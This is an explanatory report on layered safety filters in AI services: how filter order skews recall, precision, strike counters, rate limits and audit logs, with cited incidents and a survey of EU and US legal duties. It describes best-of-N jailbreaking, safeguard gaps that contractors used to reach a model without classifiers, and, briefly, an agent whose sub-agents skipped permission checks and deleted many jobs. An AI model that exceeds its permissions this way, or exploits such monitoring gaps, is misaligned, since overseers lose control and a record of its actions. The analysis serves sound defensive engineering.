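The precision estimate needs no such correction, because the judge has read every flagged request and the operator knows that 7% of the flags were right. The first filter's misses go unrecorded when the pipeline stops after that filter clears a request. If the pipeline stopped after a rejection instead, the filter's false alarms would go unrecorded.

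A later filter's figures can also mislead because an earlier filter has changed the mix of requests it receives. Suppose B catches 90% of plain biology requests but only 60% of those wrapped in role-play. If J runs first and catches every role-play request, B receives only the plain ones, and its measured recall is 90%. If J then breaks down and all 2,000 requests reach B, it catches 450 of the 500 plain requests and 900 of the 1,500 role-play requests, for a recall of 67.5%. The operator expected the backup to catch 90%, but had no data on how B handles the role-play requests that J normally stops.

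Retraining B on examples from its own log can make this worse, because the log lacks the disguised requests that J rejected. The next version of B would train on plain questions about pathogens but not on the disguised requests, which reach it only when J fails.

### Precision on live traffic

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on the traffic as well as on the filter. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful items and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. On a test set that is half harmful, 98.9% of its flags are right. On live traffic with one harmful item in 1,000, only 8.3% of its flags are right, and its F1 score drops from 94 to 15. Operators therefore can't use moderation models' F1 scores on public test sets, where harmful examples are plentiful, to work out how many live flags will be correct.

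A filter's measured precision also depends on the other filters in the chain. Suppose an image classifier would flag 1,000 uploads: 600 known abuse images, 200 new ones and 200 harmless pictures. Its precision is 80%. If the hash matcher H runs first and ends the chain on a match, the 600 known images never reach the classifier. The classifier then flags only 400 images, half of them wrongly, so its measured precision falls to 50% even though the classifier itself hasn't changed.

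This matters when interpreting the results of an image classifier for child sexual abuse material that OpenAI released in November 2026 and offers free to vetted organisations. Its model card (OpenAI, 2026) treats offline and online evaluation separately. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that, in tests on images users had uploaded, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool and find roughly the same number of abusive ones. The images it flagged were therefore about twice as likely to contain abuse as those flagged by the existing tool.

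The last figure follows from the other two. If 52 flags yield as many abusive images as 100 did before, precision rises by a factor of 100/52, or 1.9. This helps reviewers, who look at about half as many images to find the same amount of abuse. But reviewing only the images that at least one tool flagged would be enough to establish all three figures, so the comparison can't show how many abusive images both tools missed. The new classifier may also miss some images that the old one caught, even if it finds the same number overall.

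The early partners' results, also from Newsroom America, measure three different things:

- Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse material. This is precision, but only for the highest scores, and an image that really showed abuse would not count if it was already known.
- At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. That depends on the company's rules for banning users as well as on whether the flags were right.
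- SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. This is recall, for one type of content.

The first two do not show that the classifier works three times as well at fal as at invideo AI.

Measuring recall requires images whose correct label is already known. OpenAI was able to train and test the classifier on such images from past cases through the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. Precision measured in live use would not have revealed this problem.

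If reviewers on a live service checked and confirmed every flag, precision would be 100% for every group and the gap in detection rates would not appear. If Black children and another group of children each appeared in 1,000 abuse images, the classifier would flag about 613 images of Black children and between 845 and 903 of the other group. Someone who knew only the number of confirmed flags might think that Black children were victims less often and assign fewer investigators to their cases.

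Rodriguez and colleagues say their warning applies only if the test images are realistic. Past cases have their own selection problem, because they include only abuse that someone detected and reported. The researchers praise OpenAI for publishing the gap. Developers of competing classifiers have released no model cards, so outsiders can't tell whether those tools miss the same children.

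## Rate limits, strike counters and account flags

Rate-limit state affects later decisions, so a skipped check can matter after its request has ended. If stopping early leaves the violation count too low, the service may keep answering an account that its own rules would have suspended.

### What an account carries over

OpenAI limits how many requests, tokens and images a customer can use per minute or per day, and reaching any one limit triggers a refusal. A customer limited to 20 requests a minute has to wait after sending 20 short messages, even with most of a 150,000-token allowance left. These limits apply to an organisation or a project, so all the users of one company's chatbot may share them.

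Providers can count violations by individual user. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email, and it loses access if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. Developers can attach a safety identifier, a stable code for each end user, so that OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole organisation. OpenAI may block an identifier, particularly for risky biological or chemical activity, and currently cannot unblock one.

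OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a separate process for suspicious cyber activity. If an organisation doesn't use safety identifiers, the whole organisation may temporarily lose access. If it does, OpenAI may cut off only the affected user, after human review and warnings. A customer who thinks the decision is wrong can appeal before the seven-day period ends.

A flag marks an item for closer review by a person or another program. When automated tools flag an account or conversation, OpenAI assesses it and may revoke access.

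Stored counts can determine which filters run. In June 2026, OpenAI's help article *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* said that many recent risky requests in those two areas could trigger extra checks on every request from the account, whatever the subject, and that new risky activity could prolong the checks. By 31 July, the article no longer included this passage, so the practice may have changed. In a system like this, skipping a filter may leave the count too low to trigger extra checks on later requests.

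### Limiting before or after the filters

Requests that the content filters reject count against the sender's quota only if L runs before those filters. Suppose an account with a limit of 100 requests an hour sends 300 prompt attacks, all of which J would reject, and then an ordinary question within the same hour.

| | L before J | L after J |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that L counts | 100 | 0 |
| Attacks that J examines | 100 | 300 |
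| Strikes that J adds | 100 | 300 |
| The ordinary question | L refuses it | L passes it |

Running the rate limiter (L) before the filter (J) protects J from the flood, which matters more if J is a language model judge that takes a second per message. But J's strike counter then doesn't count the 200 attacks that L rejects. Running L last gives a complete strike count, but the service has to run J on unlimited traffic. This order is also fairer to a novelist whose harmless questions J keeps rejecting, because those rejections don't use up the novelist's quota.

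Microsoft applies the rate limits on its Azure OpenAI service to requests as they arrive, including those the service later rejects or never bills. Microsoft's example is input that is too long, but the same wording would cover a request that a content filter refuses. OpenAI also counts unsuccessful requests towards its per-minute limit.

Website firewalls often put the rate limiter in the middle of their rules. Amazon's firewall, AWS WAF, runs rules in order of priority and stops when one allows or blocks a request. If this happens before a rate-based rule runs, AWS doesn't count the request towards the limit. AWS's *Recommended WAF Rule Order* puts lists of blocked addresses and countries ahead of the rate limits. Those checks take little computation, even during a flood of requests. The list of addresses that are always allowed also comes before the rate limits, so the limits don't apply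 to clients on that list.

Cloudflare, which filters traffic for websites, runs a customer's own rules first, then rate limits, then the rules Cloudflare maintains. A request that the customer's rules block doesn't reach the rate limiter, but one that Cloudflare's rules block has already passed through it. Peakhour, a smaller supplier, has one rate-limiting stage before its firewall and one after. The second stage can use the firewall's results, so an operator could limit total traffic before the firewall and suspicious traffic after it.

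Microsoft's gateway for language models has separate policies for tokens and content. According to Microsoft, the token policy relies on usage figures that the model returns. The content policy blocks a harmful request before it reaches the model, so a blocked request produces no usage figure. An operator who wants to charge for rejected requests would therefore need to count requests as well as tokens. Microsoft documents status 403 for both an exhausted token quota and a content block, so the status code doesn't distinguish them.

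### Reserving quota and giving it back

Token quotas have a further problem, because nobody knows how long an answer will be until the model has finished it. If the limiter waits for the final figure, several requests can start at once and together exceed the limit. A service can prevent this by reserving quota:

1. When a request arrives, the limiter estimates the most tokens it could use. In one indivisible step, it checks that this many remain and subtracts them.
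2. The filters run, and the model runs if they all pass the request.
3. The service compares the reservation with actual use and refunds the difference.

Suppose an account may use 10,000 tokens a minute. It sends two requests, each with a 200-token prompt and a maximum answer of 4,000 tokens, so the limiter reserves 8,400 tokens and leaves 1,600. If each answer takes 200 tokens, the requests use 800 in total, and the limiter refunds the difference, which brings the balance back to 9,200.

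Now suppose J rejects both requests. If the refund is the last step of the chain, after the model, the early stop skips it. The balance stays at 1,600, and the limiter blocks a third request of the same size even though the model has written nothing. The error disappears at the end of the minute if the quota is per-minute, but accumulates if the budget is monthly.

The official documentation for Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many servers, warns about this problem. Before Kubernetes stores a requested change, modules called admission controllers check it, and the first rejection ends the request. Some of these modules also change other data. The documentation's standard example is a module that adds to a count of used quota. Any such side effect needs a process to reclaim or reconcile it, because a later check may still reject the request.

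A Kubernetes module that rewrites a request can cause the system to call earlier modules again, so an earlier module that adds to a quota count on every call could count the same request twice. Storing each quota reservation under its request's ID would prevent this. A cleanup program could also use the IDs to find and release reservations whose requests ended long ago.

AI services don't always return unused quota. Microsoft adds each request's estimated maximum token count to a running total that resets every minute, and its guide describes no correction when the answer turns out shorter. Customers can therefore reach the limit while their billed usage looks low. Microsoft advises developers who expect answers of about 200 tokens not to set the maximum at 4,000. For batch jobs, which are large sets of requests processed in the background, OpenAI counts the input tokens against the customer's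 quota when the customer submits the job and stops counting them once the job is complete.

Whether to refund a rejected request is a policy decision. A full refund has nearly the same effect as putting the limiter last, except that the request uses quota while the filters run, which limits how many requests a sender can have in progress at once. The example chain refunds rejected attacks only partly, counting each against the account as one request and no tokens, because L keeps the request count it added at the start and M never adds any tokens.

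### Ten requests and no biology flags

Suppose the example service suspends an account after three biology flags in a day. An account sends ten requests that J and B would each reject.

| After ten requests | J before B | B before J |
|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 10 | 10 |
| Strikes from J | 10 | 0 |
| Biology flags from B | 0 | 3 |
| Account | Still open | Suspended after the third request |

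When an account sends ten requests that both filters would reject, none gets an answer, but the order of the filters determines whether the account is suspended. If J runs first, B never runs, so the biology counter stays at zero and the account can still use the service. If B runs first, the third rejection triggers the suspension, and the service refuses the other seven requests without running either filter.

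The fault is in the suspension rule, whose author presumably meant to count requests for help with biological harm, but the program counts only requests that reached B and that B rejected. Enforcement can therefore be unfair. A student whose three harmless questions all trigger false alarms in B loses the account, while the account with ten serious attempts stays open. Moving B to the front would cause the same problem elsewhere, because a rule that suspends accounts after several prompt attacks would then have no strikes from J to count.

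Even a partial overlap weakens the rule. If J rejects a fraction g of an account's biology requests before B examines them, and B flags the rest, the account needs an average of 3/(1 − g) biology requests to reach its third flag. In the hypothetical month of a million requests, J rejected three-quarters of the biology requests. At that rate the average is 12 requests instead of three, and an account that sends ten in a day has only a 47% chance of reaching three flags.

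That calculation treats each request as independent. Users tend to repeat themselves, so some accounts would get a flag every time and others never would. An engineer can find the fault by running the same sequence of test requests through both orders and comparing the final counters.

No public evidence shows that a major provider has this fault. OpenAI's pages on biology and cybersecurity enforcement don't give the exact thresholds or the order in which the classifiers run. Anthropic's classifiers can run simultaneously, and if all of them finish, a rejection by one doesn't prevent another from detecting a violation.

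### Misuse spread over many requests

Even an accurate counter can miss misuse if each request looks harmless. In 2025, Anthropic expected that someone seeking a model's help with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. A count that resets every day is poorly suited to detecting activity spread over that long. To monitor computer use and possible cyber misuse, Anthropic summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries together for signs of a concerning account.

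This kind of analysis needs stored data, but under zero data retention a provider doesn't keep a business customer's prompts and answers. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers under such agreements, to enforce its usage policy. If a service deletes the text and keeps only the verdicts, nobody can run a skipped check later, so the gap in the record is permanent.

Anthropic introduced 30-day data retention with Claude Fable 5 so that it could connect activity across time and accounts. Many customers in regulated industries found this hard to accept. In response, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced in September 2026 that the data would be stored in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and signs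 of stolen credentials. The customer's own staff review the resulting flags.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the older safeguards for zero-retention customers screened requests one at a time. The new system creates a "Safety Case" when it detects a possible threat across several requests. The Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, and security teams can load it into their usual monitoring software. As an example of what single-request screening can miss, Pogorelec cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. The example comes from Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

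OpenAI previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes requests that each look like ordinary research but together may reveal an attempted cyberattack. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide on enforcement.

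These systems analyse the text, so they don't need B's counter. A monitor with access to the ten refused requests could recognise their subject even though B never ran. But it's unclear from either announcement whether the stored traffic includes requests that a real-time filter refused, and neither includes a detection rate. The systems are also for business and API customers, so they wouldn't cover someone using an ordinary consumer account.

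### One counter for all rejections

A simpler repair is a general violation counter that goes up by one whenever any content filter rejects a request. In the example, the count reaches three after the third request whether J or B runs first, and the service suspends the account.

The repair works because the counter depends only on the overall verdict. If swapping J and B doesn't change that verdict, both orders leave the same count after each request, so they also treat the next request the same way. But the service has to add one per rejected request, not one per rejecting filter. Otherwise, if J and B run in parallel and both reject a message, it would be counted twice.

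A general counter doesn't help after a mistaken clearance, because there is no rejection to count. It also counts false alarms from every filter, which makes a threshold of three too strict. Suppose an ordinary account sends 100 harmless requests a day. If B wrongly rejects 0.1% of them, independently of one another, the chance of three or more false biology flags in a day is about 0.015%. If all the filters together wrongly reject 1%, the chance of three or more rejections is about 8%. To make wrongful suspensions as rare as with biology flags alone, the operator would have to raise the threshold to seven. The account in the example would then keep its access until its seventh request.

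The larger loss is the record of the violation's type and severity. A user who tries a role-play trick to get a vulgar limerick and one who tries it to get help with a pathogen each add one to the count. OpenAI considers the severity of a violation as well as past and repeat violations when it decides on enforcement, but the count shows only repetition. The operator could count one biology violation as several minor ones, but when J stops the chain, the service has no verdict from B on which to base that weighting.

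## Logs and audit records after an early rejection

When a user appeals a suspension, or an investigator wants to know how someone got a dangerous answer, the stored records may be all that remains of the exchange. They can be incomplete for three reasons, each of which leaves different evidence.

| What is missing | Why | What may survive |
|---|---|---|
| The verdicts of skipped filters | The chain stopped before those filters ran | The request, and the verdict that stopped it |
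| The whole request | The record writer comes after the point where the chain stopped | Counters and strikes |
| Everything a filter would have flagged | One setting turns off both blocking and logging | The conversation, if the service keeps it |

### A missing verdict stored as a pass

Suppose the example service's record writer, W, runs even after a rejection. For the role-play message about pathogens, W has a rejection from J and nothing from B or O. The table shows two ways to store this result and, for comparison, the record for the student's question about antibiotics.

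| | Student's question | Pathogen message, stored wrongly | Pathogen message, stored correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| H | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| J | Pass | Reject | Reject |
| B | Pass, score 0.08 | Pass, score 0 | Not evaluated: J rejected |
| M | 350 tokens | 0 tokens | Not started |
| O | Pass | Pass | Not evaluated: J rejected |
| Result | Answered | Refused | Refused |

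A program can easily produce the wrong version by accident if it creates each record with every "flagged" field set to false and lets each filter change its own field to true when it rejects. When B never runs, its field stays false, and the reviewers' screen displays false as "pass". In O's case, the record then contains a pass for an answer that M never wrote.

An investigator who finds this record will see that B apparently scored a plain request for help with spreading a pathogen as 0, and will naturally conclude that B is broken. An engineer might then lower B's threshold to fix a fault it never had, causing more students to be refused.

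Retraining B on the stored verdicts could do more damage. In the hypothetical month of a million requests, J stopped 1,500 of the 2,000 biology requests before B examined them, so three-quarters of the biology requests in the training set would be labeled "harmless".

Leaving the field blank avoids the false pass, but searches can then miss requests. In SQL, the standard language for querying databases, comparing a blank value with anything gives "unknown", and a search returns only the rows for which its condition is true. A search for requests that B rejected therefore leaves out the pathogen message, and so does a search for requests where B's verdict is anything other than "reject". An analyst who added the results of both searches would miss 10,000 of the month's requests.

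A blank also doesn't show why a filter didn't run. J may have rejected the request, a fast classifier may have cleared it, or the operator may never have assigned B to that traffic. For offline monitors, the reason is often sampling. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, lists how much of Anthropic's internal traffic its monitors examine. One monitor covers 25% of the potentially impactful tool calls from common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal API traffic that shows signs of tool use. If a service recorded "pass" for every request its monitor didn't sample, then at the lower rate about 998 of every 1,000 entries would be passes for unexamined requests.

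Sometimes an operator can fill in a missing verdict later. B needs only the text of the request, so the operator can run it on a stored message at any time. A newer version of B may give a different verdict from the version in use when the request was rejected, so the entry should include the version and the date of the check.

O's verdict is harder to recover because O needs an answer to examine. The same is true of the check described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic runs after each of Claude's responses. The system adds a short instruction to the conversation, and Claude briefly reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the type of harm, the priority for human review, and whether Claude refused, with a sentence of explanation. On Claude Fable 5, this check flagged 78% of the conversations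 that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Since June 2026 it has also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

If Claude itself refuses a request, the assessment still runs because the refusal is a response. But if a filter stops the request before the model starts, there is no response to trigger the assessment. To find out how O would have assessed the pathogen message, the operator would have to let M answer it, even though the service had rejected it.

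### A record writer in the wrong place

If W is the last step in the chain, a rejection by J skips it. L has already raised the request count and J has added a strike, but the message's text, the time and the reason for the rejection go unrecorded. An operator who later suspends the account for too many strikes can't show the user which messages caused them. A novelist whose harmless questions J wrongly rejected would have no record to cite in an appeal.

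In the hypothetical month, L would count 1,000,000 requests and W would write 989,500 records. The missing 10,500 are exactly the requests that the service refused, so to anyone working only from W's records, the service would appear never to refuse a request.

Some attacks are visible only in the refusals. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt until one works. Suppose J rejects 299 versions and passes the 300th. If W runs only when the chain completes, it records one oddly worded request and its answer, but not the 299 failed attempts, which are the best evidence that the user was trying to get around the filter.

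Moving the log writer earlier causes the opposite problem, because a record can't include the verdict of a check that hasn't run yet. The gateway LiteLLM (2024) had this problem with guardrails that examine the model's answer. A code change on 27 December 2024 added results from guardrails that run before or during the model call to the logs that LiteLLM sends to outside monitoring and storage services. According to a comment in the code, guardrails that run after the call still had to be added, because LiteLLM sent the logs to some of these services before those guardrails had run.

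In the example chain, this order produces a misleading record whenever O rejects an answer. The log shows a successful model call and may include the harmful text, but it does not show that O withheld the answer. An investigator would reasonably conclude that the user received it.

The same code had several other ways to lose a result:

- LiteLLM skipped guardrail logging for customers without a premium licence, although the guardrail itself could still run.
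- If the request had no metadata field, LiteLLM had nowhere to attach the result.
- The code stored each result under the same name in the request's metadata, so when J and B both ran, B's result appears to have replaced J's.

The status field had only two values, "success" and "failure". The code handled every exception the same way, whether a guardrail had raised it to reject the request or had crashed, so a reader would have had to tell the two apart from the text of the error message. There was no value for a guardrail that never ran, so a missing entry could mean that the chain had stopped early, that nobody had requested the guardrail, or that the customer had the wrong licence.

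A later proposal, a 2026 contribution to LiteLLM, includes a commit titled "skip logging for blocked requests and strip sensitive headers from requests". *Refactor and changes in Akto Guardrails to use logging_only mode*, a page from the performance-testing service CodSpeed, lists the commit. The contribution concerns LiteLLM's integration with one supplier, Akto, rather than its logging in general.

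That title is weak evidence of a gap. Akto's guardrail presumably has to receive a request to block it, so the contributor may only have wanted to avoid sending Akto a second copy. The page lists the contribution as closed, which doesn't show whether LiteLLM adopted it.

The old comment and the proposal don't establish how LiteLLM behaves now. LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (March 2026) explains that when a custom guardrail runs, the gateway logs the outcome so that it can appear in usage records and traces. The report gives more detail than the 2024 code, but it doesn't specify whether the log entry for a model call includes the verdict of a guardrail that runs after the call. An operator can test a particular version by setting an output guardrail to reject a harmless phrase, getting the model to write that phrase, and looking for the rejection in the log.

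### One switch for blocking and logging

A log can also be empty because someone turned it off. This happened for eleven months on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. The company disclosed the failure in its Risk Report of 14 August 2026, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes it in detail.

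Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 these classifiers blocked nothing on the feedback platforms. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models instead of only rating a fixed set of answers. Outside vendors had vetted these users, but many vendors had no screening that could stop the kind of person the classifiers were meant to block.

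The cause was a flag meant only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging of whatever the classifiers would have flagged. As a result, the system would not have blocked a request for help with a biological weapon or alerted a reviewer to it.

A shared setting, fixed in advance, prevented the biology classifiers from affecting this traffic. This was not short-circuit evaluation, because no earlier filter had rejected the requests or cleared them as harmless. Changing the order of the filters would have made no difference.

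Blocking and logging are separate functions, so there are four possible combinations:

| | Logging on | Logging off |
|---|---|---|
| **Blocking on** | The filter stops harmful requests and reviewers can study them | The filter stops harmful requests but leaves no record of them |
| **Blocking off** | Requests go through, and reviewers can see what the filter would have stopped | Requests go through and nobody finds out |

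A single flag can only turn blocking and logging both on or both off. Someone testing a model internally may have a good reason to turn off blocking, but usually has no reason to turn off logging. They need blocking off and logging on, which TrueFoundry's gateway offers under the name "Audit". *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an engineering blog post about the incident, argues that logs should keep running whenever someone disables blocking, whether for a test or in an emergency.

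The Anthropic incident had a different cause, but it is relevant to early rejection because both leave nothing in a filter's log. If the log has no biology flags, nobody may have asked about biological weapons, J may have stopped every such request first, or the filter may have been off. A reader can't tell which from the log alone.

The absence of any flags from the feedback platforms was a warning sign that the classifier was not working on that traffic. Some of the contractors were red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to get harmful answers from the models, and a working classifier would almost certainly have flagged some of their attempts. But only someone who looked at that traffic separately would have seen the problem, because flags from other products could easily have hidden it in a company-wide total.

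Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February 2026 while the classifiers were still off, did not consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk. The company has since raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low". It also now considers other, similar failures more likely because of this discovery.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that this is the right worry and is struck by how long such mistakes last and how much traffic they affect. If someone claimed to have got past the classifiers, Mowshowitz would think they had quite likely found a route where the classifiers weren't running, rather than a prompt the classifiers failed to detect.

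A second failure on the same platforms supports this view. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, which gave them about two weeks of access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking biology classifiers. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip in April 2026 and closed it off within 90 minutes.

### Searching the transcripts afterwards

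Anthropic could still investigate the eleven months because it had kept the transcripts. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent on the platforms during that time, with instructions to flag harmful biological content. According to The Next Web, the results were:

| Source of the transcript | Flagged as high risk | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same infrastructure | 757 | None mentioned |
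| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of the conversations contained potentially dual-use information, which could support legitimate research or help build a weapon. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

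The search is good evidence that contractors did not openly and routinely ask for help with biological weapons, but weaker evidence about a careful individual. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have given them what they needed. Such a person's transcripts would be among the 378, where a dangerous question looks like part of the job. A random sample of 30 had an 8% chance of including a malicious transcript if there was one among the 378, and about a 57% chance of including at least one if there were ten. Even if the sample included one, the reader would have had to tell a real attempt from an assigned one.

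The published figures also don't include a check of the transcripts Sonnet 5 did not flag, so they give no estimate of how much it missed. This search could have missed a disguised request, such as one that calls chemical reagents "food flavorings", just as a live filter might.

The argument from short conversations depends on Anthropic's expectation that someone building a weapon would need a model's help over weeks. Mowshowitz points out that someone who already knows most of what they need might be stuck on only one or two problems, and a single conversation could solve one.

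A live flag also allows a faster response than a late search. If a classifier had flagged a contractor in June 2025, Anthropic could have stopped their access the same day. By the time of the search, a contractor could have had the answer for most of a year.

Without the transcripts, Anthropic would have had nothing to search. Some services keep classifier results but delete the text. If one switch turned off both monitoring and logging, such a service would have neither. At Anthropic, for example, an employee whose AI use was outside both logging and automated monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic noticed only because of the deletions. It believes the agent meant to delete only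 its own jobs, but it can't confirm this because there is no monitoring record.

Reviewers can also use retained transcripts to answer questions that nobody thought to ask at the time. In *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Stan (2026) describes a larger search for cases where models had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests. The search identified four such tests, all built by the same outside partner. A stored verdict from B would not have helped, because B checks only for biological harm.

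The same approach would work for early rejections, as long as the service stores the requests it refuses. If an operator had kept the text of the 10,000 requests that J rejected in the hypothetical month, they could run B on all of them and find the 1,500 that concerned biology. But if W never ran after a rejection, those requests would be missing.

### When a log holds too much

Keeping more records also creates more places where private information can leak. In March 2026, LiteLLM disclosed that its guardrail logs could expose customers' credentials. A request to an AI service usually includes an Authorization header, which contains the sender's API key or another credential. LiteLLM keeps the headers while it handles a request but is not supposed to log them.

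The leak happened in four steps:

1. A customer's own guardrail returned the entire request as its result, instead of just a verdict.
2. LiteLLM prepared that result for logging but did not remove the headers.
3. It sent the result to its usage records and to any monitoring services that the customer had connected.
4. People with access to those records could read the credentials as plain text.

Administrators could see the usage records, and anyone with access to the monitoring service could see the traces sent to it. The fault didn't let outsiders past LiteLLM's login or change any model's behaviour, but LiteLLM rated its severity as high and listed its duration as unknown. It advised customers to upgrade to version 1.82.3 or later, replace any credentials that might have appeared in the logs, and limit who could read the logs.

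A leaked API key can also make the safety records misleading. If someone uses a stolen key to send prompt attacks to the example service, J records the strikes against the key's owner. The logs would be complete and accurate about what J did, but would attribute the attacks to the wrong person.

Running every filter on every request would increase this kind of exposure if each filter wrote its own log entry. In LiteLLM's case, a guardrail skipped after an early rejection could not leak anything for that request. But the leak happened because the whole request was copied into a field that needed only a result. An entry that records only verdicts, such as "J: reject; B: not evaluated", contains no credentials.

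The text of a refused request is harder to make safe, because the sensitive part may be the part an investigator needs. A person who describes a suicidal crisis may trigger a filter, and the log then holds a very private message. A log that includes answers withheld by O also contains the harmful material that the service decided not to release. By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read retained conversations, and human review happens only through a controlled process. This restriction reduces the number of people who could misuse the text but still allows a program to search it, as Sonnet 5 did.

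## What the law requires providers to record and report

The main EU and US rules on AI logs, moderation decisions and child sexual abuse material do not require a provider to run every filter. They impose duties based on system events, decisions about users and facts the provider knows, and a skipped filter usually produces none of these. Losing the record of a whole request is a bigger legal risk, because the provider may be unable to explain what it did.

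| Rule | When the duty arises | If a filter never runs | If the record writer never runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | The AI system is high-risk | Probably no breach | Possible breach, from December 2027 at the earliest |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 17 | A hosting service restricts a user's content or account | Probably no breach | Likely breach if the service can't state the facts behind its decision |
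| US law, 18 U.S.C. 2258A | The provider has actual knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material | Probably no breach, even if the filter would have recognised the image | Breach if the provider loses material it has reported |

### Logs of high-risk AI systems

The AI Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. Examples in the National Law Review include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because people can misuse it, but the duties would apply to the example chain if an employer used it to screen job applications. Three articles matter here:

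- **Article 12** requires that high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)". As the European Commission's *Article 12* page sets out, the logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring the system once it is on the market, and to monitoring its operation in use.
- **Article 19**, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, requires the system's provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
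- **Article 26** gives the same duty to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* page adds that the deployer must monitor how the system operates.

Suppose the employer's chain receives a security specialist's CV that describes a prompt attack they once investigated. J mistakes this for a real attack and rejects the CV, so M never assesses the applicant. B's missing score hardly matters, because a filter that didn't run is not obviously an "event". J's rejection clearly is an event, and it denies the applicant a chance at the job. The employer needs the log to find out whether J often rejects security specialists. A chain that skipped W after a rejection would keep no record of these applicants, which would be hard to reconcile with Article 12. A switch that turned off logging together with blocking, like the one on Anthropic's feedback platforms,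 would have the same problem.

The duty to keep logs covers logs that the high-risk system itself generates. If the employer puts a separate gateway in front of a system it bought, and the gateway stops the CV, the system may have nothing to log. It's unclear whether the duty would then cover the gateway's log.

The AI Act sets a detailed minimum for what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the people who verified the results, and "the input data for which the search has led to a match". The minimum does not include input data from searches without a match. An image that matched nothing and an image that never reached the search would therefore both be missing from the record of matches.

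A 2026 paper, *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, defends a stricter reading. It argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough when people and high-risk AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or a lack of human oversight. On this reading, the employer's log should probably show whether a person reviewed J's rejection, though it still wouldn't need a verdict from B.

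These logging duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them for uses such as employment and credit from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. Most systems on the market when the duties start are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Swapping the order of two filters probably isn't a significant change if every verdict stays the same. The postponement didn't change the wording of Article 12, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page.

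Since 2 December 2026, another part of the Omnibus has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for other purposes if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A recital, which explains the law but creates no duty, lists "runtime prompt guardrails, content classification and filtering mechanisms" as possible safeguards. Their adequacy depends on whether they reliably prevent such images, and a chain that stops at the first rejection can do that as well as one that runs every filter. But the provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report, and it can't observe what a skipped filter would have found.

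### Reasons for a moderation decision

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users a right to an explanation, called a statement of reasons. It applies to hosting services, which store information at users' request. According to Husovec's *Fair Moderation Process* (2024), providers must give a user a statement when they restrict payments, the service or the account, or the visibility of the user's content. They don't need to give one for deceptive high-volume commercial content, for decisions that an authority ordered, or to users whose electronic contact details they don't have.

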